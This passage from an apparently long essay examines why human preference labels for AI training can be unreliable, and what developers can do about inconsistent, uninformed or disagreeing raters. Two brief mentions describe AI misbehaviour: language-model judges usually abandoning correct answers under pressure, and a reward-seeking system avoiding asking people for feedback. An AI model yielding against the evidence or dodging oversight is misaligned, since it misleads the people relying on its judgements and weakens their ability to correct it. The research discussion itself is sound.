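Eight of the 44 repeats concerned factual questions, and the researchers labelled seven of them non-attitudes. One annotator gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same correct explanation of whether one can bury a geocache, a container that players hide for others to find. The researchers reasoned that the answer's quality could not explain the gap, which assumes the annotator could tell that the answer was correct. If not, the annotator may have trusted it one time and doubted it the other. This is an inference, since nobody asked the annotator.

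The same doubt applies to one annotator's scores of 100 and 0 for the two reactor requests. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, but the annotator may have opposed sabotage without knowing that manipulating boron levels could be dangerous. This explanation is also an inference, though the results for the three pairs of equivalent requests give it some support.

| Pair of equivalent requests | Annotators who scored both | Scores more than 30 points apart |
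|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 91 | 24.2% |
| Looking for weaknesses in software | 90 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 5.0% |

Missing knowledge would produce this pattern, since the first two pairs use technical language and the third doesn't, but alarming words might produce it too. The third pair is also so harmless that both requests received an average score of 6.2, which left little room for large gaps. To separate the explanations, a researcher could tell annotators that both reactor requests involve disabling safety systems and see whether the gap closes.

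The label affects how the data is used. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and asking more carefully about constructed preferences. If an annotator's problem was that they didn't understand reactors, excluding their scores would discard a sincere objection to sabotage, and better wording would help only if it explained the danger.

### How much filtering changed the verdicts

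Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency affects collective judgements. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and divided the variance of each annotator's scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that annotator's scores. They treated a low ratio as consistent.

This ratio can treat as inconsistency what the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index would count as discrimination, because it doesn't measure whether someone gives the same answer twice. An annotator who scores every privacy request at 80 will have a low ratio, while one who carefully separates minor from serious invasions of privacy will have a higher one.

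Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. The ratio correlated with the average harm score at −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. But some of them may just have given lower scores to the milder requests within each theme.

Ghafouri and colleagues report as their main result that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, but the correct figure seems to be about 11%. They repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them scored a request above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to combine the two, since 28 is 18.7% of 150, but only the 17 changes come from filtering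 out inconsistent annotators. There is no answer key to show whether the new verdicts were better, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

In that study, demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the variation in the ratio among 97 annotators, and the ratio varied more between themes than between people. Litvinova and colleagues similarly found that how often doctors changed their diagnoses varied more between images than between doctors. Developers should therefore repeat questions on each subject instead of looking for a few bad raters.

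### Their replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several objections, including that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for annotators and items, could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment, and that the errors tend towards permissive judgements. The first reply is persuasive, but it also counts against their own scheme, because missing knowledge needs yet another treatment.

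Another objection is that the annotators were just careless. The reply is that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. This is some evidence against carelessness, but inconsistencies caused by missing knowledge would also vary with content.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that systematic errors may not average out, in reply to the objection that existing methods already work well enough because errors do. They admit that the effect on finished models is unknown. They accept that full testing is expensive, but think that repeating a small share of items would already be informative. Some people expect human feedback to matter less as developers rely more on rewards that a program can check. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this possible, but point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on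 human judgements.

### Letting raters say that they cannot tell

A rater who knows that she can't judge will often say so if she has the option. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, adding "I don't know" to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers. Saravanan and colleagues proved that abstentions provide information that repeated choices can't. Separate buttons for "I don't know" and "no preference" distinguish missing knowledge from indifference.

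Some raters will guess anyway, and others may press "I cannot tell" to avoid effort. A developer can check for both by including a few easy pairs and a few that almost nobody could judge.

### Questions with known answers

Questions with known answers can expose a misconception if the developer looks at which ones the rater gets wrong. Suppose Ines judges ten pairs in which the tidy code has a security flaw and ten in which it is the safer version. She gets all the first ten wrong and all the second ten right, scoring 10 out of 20. Someone guessing would also get about 10 right, but their mistakes would be spread over both groups.

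Small tests are imprecise. If a rater gets 14 of 20 questions right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The result also applies only to the kind of knowledge tested, so her score on password questions is weak evidence of how well she judges medical advice.

When there is no answer key, developers often use expert judgements instead. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested how well experts agree. They had four language models write 360 responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute training session together, then separately scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Each then gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

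Agreement was poor on all eight qualities. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 count as poor. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. Alpha was −0.203 for how well a response stated the AI's limits.

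Most of the disagreement about limits came from different standards. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and said in the interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the second gave a 4. Both applied a clear standard and could defend it, so their disagreement is not evidence that either was incompetent.

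Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from different clinical philosophies and that more training wouldn't remove it. That is plausible for reminders of the AI's limits, although part of the disagreement may come from raters reading the question differently. Asking them separately whether a response includes a reminder and whether it should include one would show how much.

The conclusion is less convincing for the likelihood that a response would cause harm, where the correlation was 0.161. Rating this likelihood is partly a prediction, and if two experts make different predictions about the same thing, at least one of them is inaccurate. But the psychiatrists didn't know who would read the response, and may have imagined different people. One of them remarked that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk, so the experts may also have lacked knowledge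 that nobody has.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about those that risked shaming people with attention deficits (0.46 points). But each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so we don't know how often they would have scored the same response differently a second time. Three psychiatrists are also too few to represent the profession.

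### Asking raters how sure they are, and why

Confidence can help identify guessing. In the studies that Litvinova and colleagues reanalysed, doctors were less confident about the images that divided their colleagues, although they didn't know how the others had answered. When an expert gives two conflicting diagnoses and there is nothing better to go on, Litvinova and colleagues suggest trusting the one the expert was more confident about.

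In their model, this advice fails when most cues in an image point to the wrong diagnosis, because the more confident answer is then more likely to be wrong. Doctors were confident about the images most of them agreed on, whether or not the majority was right.

Asking for reasons seems more promising, since Ines might say that she chose the tidy code because it looked safe, but people's explanations can be unreliable. Wu tested their reliability with choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with the option they rejected.

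Wu recruited 50 people online, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants reported the swap in 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

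One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Other explanations fitted the original choice instead, or were too vague to fit either answer.

The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of why someone made a choice. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation records the choice before anyone could swap it. It also doesn't show that participants had no preferences. They may have found the two answers nearly equal, forgotten which one they chose, or assumed that the website had made a mistake. The researcher counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said so, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only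 in a questionnaire at the end.

A swap is also a poor test of competence. Ines would probably notice if the page showed the clumsy code, because she cares about tidiness, but she would still be wrong about which code is safe. The swap may also change the preferences it is meant to test, since Wu cites earlier experiments in which people carried a swapped preference over into later choices.

Using AI judges in place of people doesn't avoid the problem. Wu told 15 older language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, and nine almost always corrected the mistake. When Wu instead named their choice correctly but pressed them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

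### Supplying the missing fact

The most direct test for missing knowledge is to give the rater the missing fact and ask again. If Ines sees a visitor use text input to break into the database through the tidy code, and then prefers the clumsy code, she probably chose the tidy code at first because she didn't know about the flaw.

*RLHS* (2025) reports a study with a similar design. Participants used an AI assistant in a simulated marketplace, decided whether to buy something and rated their satisfaction. They then received hindsight information about their decision and rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. Assistants trained on simulated hindsight received higher second ratings than those trained on immediate feedback (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸). This suggests that training on immediate ratings had rewarded some behaviour that people valued less once they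 knew more. The study mainly compared ways of training assistants, so it doesn't directly show how many individual ratings changed because of missing knowledge.

Persuasion can also change a rating. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by a language model for or against an answer could change how plausible people found it. The researchers chose that model because four annotators found its explanations the most believable. So when a rating changes after the rater reads an explanation, or facts from an AI assistant, the change doesn't prove that the rater gained missing knowledge.

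Raters may also follow an instruction without agreeing with it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people a rule for judging which of two paths in a game was better, and later asked how often they agreed with it, on a scale from 1 to 7. One group's answers averaged 6.3, while those of another group, which was taught a different rule, averaged 4.2. The second group's training may have made some choices more uniform without making them better reflect what the raters wanted.

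Comparison groups can help to separate these explanations. Suppose a developer divides raters at random into three groups before asking them again. One learns nothing new, one learns the relevant fact, and one reads an equally polished argument that contains no relevant information. With invented numbers, the share of raters who change their answer might look like this:

| Before judging again | Missing knowledge | Changing preference | Yielding to any argument |
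|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| The relevant fact | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| A polished but irrelevant argument | 10% | 40% | 60% |

The first group shows how often raters change their minds anyway, and the third shows how easily an argument sways them. Real groups will contain all three kinds of rater, so the results would identify the main cause more reliably for a group than for Ines alone.

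The test doesn't show why a rater keeps her first answer after hearing the fact. Ines might still choose the tidy code because she doesn't mind the risk, or because she didn't understand the explanation. A question she could answer only if she understood it, such as what a malicious visitor could now do to her shop, would help distinguish the two.

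## What to do about each cause, and when a choice may be overruled

Once tests have shown why a rater's choices are unreliable, a developer can look for a remedy that fits.

| Cause | What may help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge or a misconception | Another rater, better information or an easier question | Asking the same person again |
| Unsettled preference | Keeping the uncertainty, or asking what matters this time | An expert's opinion |
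| Value difference | Learning a separate reward for each group, or letting each user choose | Averaging everyone's choices |

When a rater can't make part of a judgement, the developer can ask an easier question that leaves that part out. For example, the developer could ask Ines only what she wants, whether she cares more about short code or about keeping strangers away from her customers' data, and use a security test to find the flaw.

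When a preference is unsettled, there may be no hidden answer to find. The economist Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), thinks that people probably construct their preferences only when they have to choose. A system can keep both possibilities open and ask when the answer is worth the interruption. Suppose Ines loses 1 unit of reward if the tone is wrong and 0.2 if the system asks her a question. If the system assigns each tone an equal probability of suiting her today, she loses 0.5 on average when it guesses, so it should ask. If it assigns one tone a 90% probability, she loses only 0.1 on average, so it should use that tone without asking.

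When raters differ in their values, copying their split at random is a poor way to represent both sides. If 70% of users want friendly answers and 30% want formal ones, a chatbot that is always friendly suits 70% of them. One that is friendly 70% of the time, whoever is asking, suits users only 58% of the time. One that learns or asks which tone each user wants could suit nearly everyone. Where a single output has to serve the whole group, somebody must decide how to weigh the two sides, even with better data about the raters.

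### Choosing whom to ask

Finding another rater raises the question of which one, and whether the answer will be worth the cost. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulations always asked the most expert rater. Freedman and colleagues treat the choice as part of a larger planning problem, the hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a system repeatedly picks one of several options and sees how well each pays. Here the system receives the reward but can't see it. At each step it has two kinds of action:

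- It can take an option, which produces an item at random from that option's own mix. The system sees the item but not its reward.
- It can ask a particular rater to compare two items. This may cost something, and it uses up a step that could have earned a reward.

The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less.

In their main example, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask the three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50, about kinds of paper. Application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average relevance of 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers had a relevance of 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference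 would be better. Application papers are the most relevant kind in both cases, so the system has to learn how much the kinds differ in relevance as well as their order.

Their algorithm, active teacher selection, works roughly as follows:

1. List the possible rewards for each kind of item and the possible mixes for each option, and give every combination a probability.
2. Simulate many possible futures, and estimate how much reward each available action would lead to.
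3. Take the most promising action, which may be an option or a question to a particular rater.
4. Update the probabilities with the result and return to step 2.

The algorithm needs each rater's β. Freedman and colleagues estimate it by having all the raters judge the same pair many times. Since the gap between the two items is the same for everyone, a rater whose log-odds of picking the better item are twice another's has twice the β. This gives only the ratios between the raters' βs, unless someone supplies the size of the gap. In a simulation with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. This is accurate enough to tell a careful rater from a careless one, but not to measure a β of 0.01.

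Freedman and colleagues tested active teacher selection on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. They compared it with simpler methods that explore at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stick with whichever conference looks best. Active teacher selection earned the most reward and learned the most accurate values. The simpler methods with 100 or 200 exploratory steps found the best conference about as often, but earned less reward while exploring. When the algorithm could decide when to ask for feedback but not whom to ask, it usually failed to find the best conference.

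The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler methods, because Freedman and colleagues had them rely on the professor with a β of 0.01, whose answers are barely better than random. Some of the advantage may therefore come from access to a better professor rather than from planning.

They also applied the algorithm to a simulated vaccine trial, in which the "raters" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory test, each more accurate and more expensive than the last. Active teacher selection identified the best vaccine. A baseline that chose at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more reward during the trial, but learned nothing about which vaccine worked. A system that aims only at short-term reward may similarly avoid asking people for feedback, because asking lowers that reward.

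The framework assumes that all raters want the same things. This is reasonable for Ines's code, where the system would learn to ask a security engineer, but it could do harm when applied to tone. If the engineer always prefers formal answers while Ines wavers, the system may treat the engineer as the more rational judge of the same reward and ask the engineer which tone Ines should get.

### What a noisier rater can reveal

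A rater who never makes mistakes shows which of two outputs is better, but not by how much. A rater who makes more mistakes when the outputs are close in value also gives information about the size of the gap. The table shows how often raters with three different values of β pick the better output. The last column shows how many answers about one pair are needed to tell a gap of 1 from a gap of 3, if a difference of about two standard errors is enough.

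| β | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 50.75% | About 38,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | About 24 |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Too many to be practical |

Freedman and colleagues suggest that their system will sometimes learn more from the noisy professor than from the rational one. The principle is right, but a professor with a β of 0.01 illustrates it poorly. The experiments lasted only 1,000 steps, far too few to estimate the size of a gap in value from that professor's answers.

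Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, tested the principle with more useful raters. They simulated 21 people, with β spaced evenly from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. Before each question, the system calculated whose answer would, on average, make its estimate of the rewards most accurate, and asked that person.

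Over 100 questions, this worked better than always asking the most rational person, choosing a person at random or always asking someone with a β of 1. The most informative β also fell as learning went on. At first the system needed reliable answers to work out which features people liked. Once it had established that people preferred clean restaurants, for example, it could learn more about how strong that preference was from someone who sometimes chose a dirtier one.

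This works only if mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. A rater who is always right, but whose faulty button reverses a fifth of the answers, will pick the better output 80% of the time whether the gap is 1 or 3. The method also fails for Ines's misconception, because she picks the tidy code every time. Barnett and colleagues assume that the system already knows each person's β, and acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic bias.

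### Giving raters help

Developers may prefer to help the rater they already have. AI assistance is an obvious way to do this, but a rater who sees an AI's opinion may simply adopt it. Recchia and colleagues presented two experiments on this problem at AAAI 2026. The questions had right answers and came from law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to a chatbot whose answers were right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so they would have done better by always accepting the chatbot's answer. Half of them read arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

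In the other experiment, which gave people more time, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an AI's answer, again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received an AI-written list of points to check. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. A comparison group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing an AI's answer also got 73% right, and two of them scored higher than all 106 of the others.

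Researching the AI's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. The list of points to check may also have been weak, since experts judged only about 40% of the points likely to help. The AI models used are long outdated, but if a better model is wrong less often, its remaining mistakes may be even harder to doubt.

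People and AI can be more accurate together than either is alone, which is called complementarity. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 factual sentences from a chatbot's answers. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Help for raters may also work better if it contains evidence and no verdict.

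The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations from web pages worked best. They raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's conclusion was right, and did not lower it when the conclusion was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and conclusion, their accuracy rose to 86% if the AI was right, but was significantly worse than that of unaided raters if it was wrong.

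With this evidence, combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may be due to practice, because the raters with evidence worked later than the unaided raters and many had probably done the task before. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and combined accuracy reached 90.3% without any help. By then, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting the help as raters improve.

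These results suggest that it is better to show Ines a visitor breaking into the database than to tell her that an AI reviewer prefers the clumsy code. The reviewer's verdict might change her choice without changing what she understands.

Whether there is a security flaw is a question of fact, but a preference may depend only on the person. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. A chatbot could therefore leave the search for security flaws to a test or another AI, and let Ines choose the tone. Confidence alone wouldn't produce this division, because an AI might be very confident about which tone she likes and still be wrong.

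### Correcting the training examples

If raters remain unreliable despite help, developers can still change how they use the comparisons. Before learning from comparisons, a language model usually learns from demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. On hard tasks, the people who write the demonstrations get things wrong too, and the model copies their mistakes.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use comparisons to correct the demonstrations. Each round of their method works as follows:

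1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it didn't see.
3. Ask a rater to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lost, up to a limit such as 15% of the total, starting with the choices the rater was most confident about.

Developers then train a fresh model on the corrected examples. Splitting the data matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in the examples it was trained on.

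Ye and colleagues first tested this with small language models standing in for unreliable people. The small models wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons for larger models, on mathematics, database code and following instructions safely. DPO produced little or no improvement, while correcting the examples helped on all three tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to DPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the comparisons are unreliable, DPO needs a strong penalty to avoid learning their errors, but this also keeps the model close to its starting point, including the mistakes it copied from the demonstrations.

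They then tested people under time pressure, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One person who was asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method) described an unmapped forest. A rater replaced this with a model's correct explanation. After two rounds, correcting the demonstrations had again helped more than DPO.

The method still depends on raters choosing well enough. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations and 70% of the new answers are right, independently of each other, and there is no limit on replacements. Exactly one is right in 46% of comparisons. A rater who picks the right one 65% of the time raises the share of correct examples from 60% to 72%. Someone with Ines's misconception, who picks the right one only 30% of the time, lowers it to 56%. The method suits raters who are hurried or unsure, but it can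 spread a misconception just as DPO can. Ye and colleagues didn't test training with a separate reward model, which might handle unreliable comparisons differently from DPO.

### The danger of calling someone incompetent

Many of these remedies require a system or its developer to decide that a person's choice doesn't show what the person wants. This power is dangerous because anyone who dislikes a rater's choice could call it a misconception, replace it with another choice and claim to have followed the rater's real wishes. Ines would have no defence if the developer treated her objections as further proof that she doesn't understand.

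One objection to overruling choices is that it is paternalistic. In a discussion of how economists measure welfare, Thoma (2020) mentions one definition of paternalism as a lack of deference to a person's own subjective interests. Thoma credits the traditional approach, which infers preferences from choices, with humility about other people's interests. An observer who decides which choices count gives up much of that humility.

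Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could vary with seniority, education or cultural background, which could lead a system to stop asking some groups and lose their views. They suggest checking the estimates for bias and setting rules for how often the system asks each group.

But deferring to every choice has consequences too. If a chatbot always gives Ines the tidy code, she will end up with a shop that she would be horrified to own if she knew about the flaw. Often the chatbot can instead tell her about the flaw and let her decide. A developer who is training on old comparisons and can't reach the raters doesn't have that option, but can give a label less weight. This is a milder step than refusing a user's request because it doesn't stop anyone from getting what they ask for, though it still affects which answers later users see.

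### What the person would choose if they understood

A common answer to the objection appeals to the person's own informed preference, meaning what they would choose if they understood the options. The definition of competence relies on this standard. It makes the developer answerable to Ines's aims instead of the developer's own, and it has a long history in philosophy. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising he is dehydrated. A fully informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids, and Railton takes this as a guide to what is good for him.

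Railton asks what an informed person would want for their uninformed self, rather than for their informed self. If Ines knew everything about programming, she might want a bare outline to complete herself. But she would probably want her actual self, who can't complete it safely, to have finished code.

Philosophers have criticised the standard. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one person could grasp what every possible life is like from the inside. What it is like to live in a traditional community, for example, may depend partly on never having known anything else. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), questions whether someone transformed by so much knowledge would still have the authority to speak for the original person.

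These criticisms have less force for the flawed code, because Ines only needs to learn one fact, not imagine another life or become a different person. A developer can demonstrate that fact in a few minutes, and we can be fairly sure that she would then choose the safe code.

The standard gives little guidance on tone, because Ines has nothing left to learn about the two answers. A developer could go further and ask which tone she would prefer after reading a lot about good writing. But that preference might depend on what she read and in which order, and it isn't clear why it should count for more than her current one.

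In both cases, there is also a risk that the developer misjudges what Ines would choose if she were informed. Nobody observes that choice, so the developer has to predict it, and may predict that she would agree with the developer.

### Discounting only demonstrable misunderstandings

Economists have developed a more cautious rule, which is to look for evidence that a choice rested on a misunderstanding. Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, about outcomes that people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about the means to those outcomes. In Bernheim's example, Norma chooses a yellow box over a red one because she remembers it as containing bananas. It actually contains pears, and she prefers the apples in the red box to pears. Nothing is wrong with her direct judgement that apples are better than pears, but her indirect judgement about which box to choose is wrong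 because she was mistaken about the contents.

Bernheim argues that economic research gives us reason to reject only indirect judgements, and only when it shows that the person misunderstood how the options lead to outcomes. An observer may think Norma values apples too highly, but that is just a difference of opinion. This restriction also avoids the circularity he finds in common definitions of a mistake, where a mistake is a choice that conflicts with true preferences, and true preferences are inferred from the choices that aren't mistakes.

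Ines's choice of tidy code is like Norma's choice of the yellow box. Ines wants the code only for what it will do, and she is wrong about that. Her choice of tone is much closer to Norma's choice between fruits.

The choices that remain after discarding mistaken ones may still conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Otherwise the comparison stays open. In Bernheim's example, someone values an object at anything from $3 to $5, depending on how the question is asked. If there is no reason to discard any of these answers, we can conclude only that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to the person.

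To apply the rule, we need to decide which features of a situation belong to the outcome and which are only conditions of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel treat the order of the options, a default or an irrelevant number as conditions of the choice. Hunger and passing moods belong to the outcome, because they affect what the person will experience. So if Ines enjoys friendly answers in one mood and formal answers in another, her choices don't conflict, and a good chatbot would match her mood. If she chooses whichever answer comes first, her choices conflict, and neither tone counts as better.

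The table compares the two standards.

| Ines's choice | What she would choose if informed | Bernheim and Rangel's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy code, not knowing about the flaw | Safe code, if we have predicted her correctly | Discard this choice and look for one she made with understanding |
| Tidy code, after showing that she understands the flaw | Tidy code | Tidy code, if she always chooses it once she understands |
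| A tone that suits her mood | The same tone | The same tone |
| Whichever tone comes first | No clear answer | Neither tone is better |

In the first row, the rule discards her choice but doesn't replace it with a choice of safe code. To replace it, we need to see what she picks once she understands the flaw, or have other good evidence of what she would pick. Bernheim accepts evidence other than choices for this purpose, such as people's reports of their own well-being.

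The rule also leaves some disputes open on purpose. Observers may disagree about whether to trust Ines's request for explanations on a quiet day or her request for finished code under a deadline. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle such disagreements, so their framework can keep both choices and leave the ambiguity in place. A chatbot could avoid choosing between the two requests by supplying the finished code with an optional explanation.

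Requiring anyone who discards a choice to justify doing so answers the charge of paternalism. Bernheim and Rangel's framework works even with conflicting choices, so a developer can't discard one merely to make the rest consistent. The developer also needs evidence other than their own disapproval. For Ines, the tests for missing knowledge could provide it, for example if she switches to the safe code once she has seen the break-in. No comparable evidence could show that she is mistaken about liking a friendly answer.

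The rule would be too cautious if applied literally to raters' data. If Ines understands the flaw but clicks on the wrong answer 5% of the time, she has a 64% chance of picking the flawed code at least once in 20 comparisons. A single slip would leave the question open, even though she clearly prefers the safe code. A developer would have to allow for some random noise, and deciding how much requires some of the judgement that the rule was meant to avoid.

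Both standards also concern only what is good for Ines. Under either one, she could have the tidy code if she understood the flaw and still wanted it. But the code would put her customers' data at risk, and the customers had no part in the choice. A chatbot that refused to write it in order to protect them would be overruling Ines, but it wouldn't be paternalistic, because the refusal wouldn't be for her own good.
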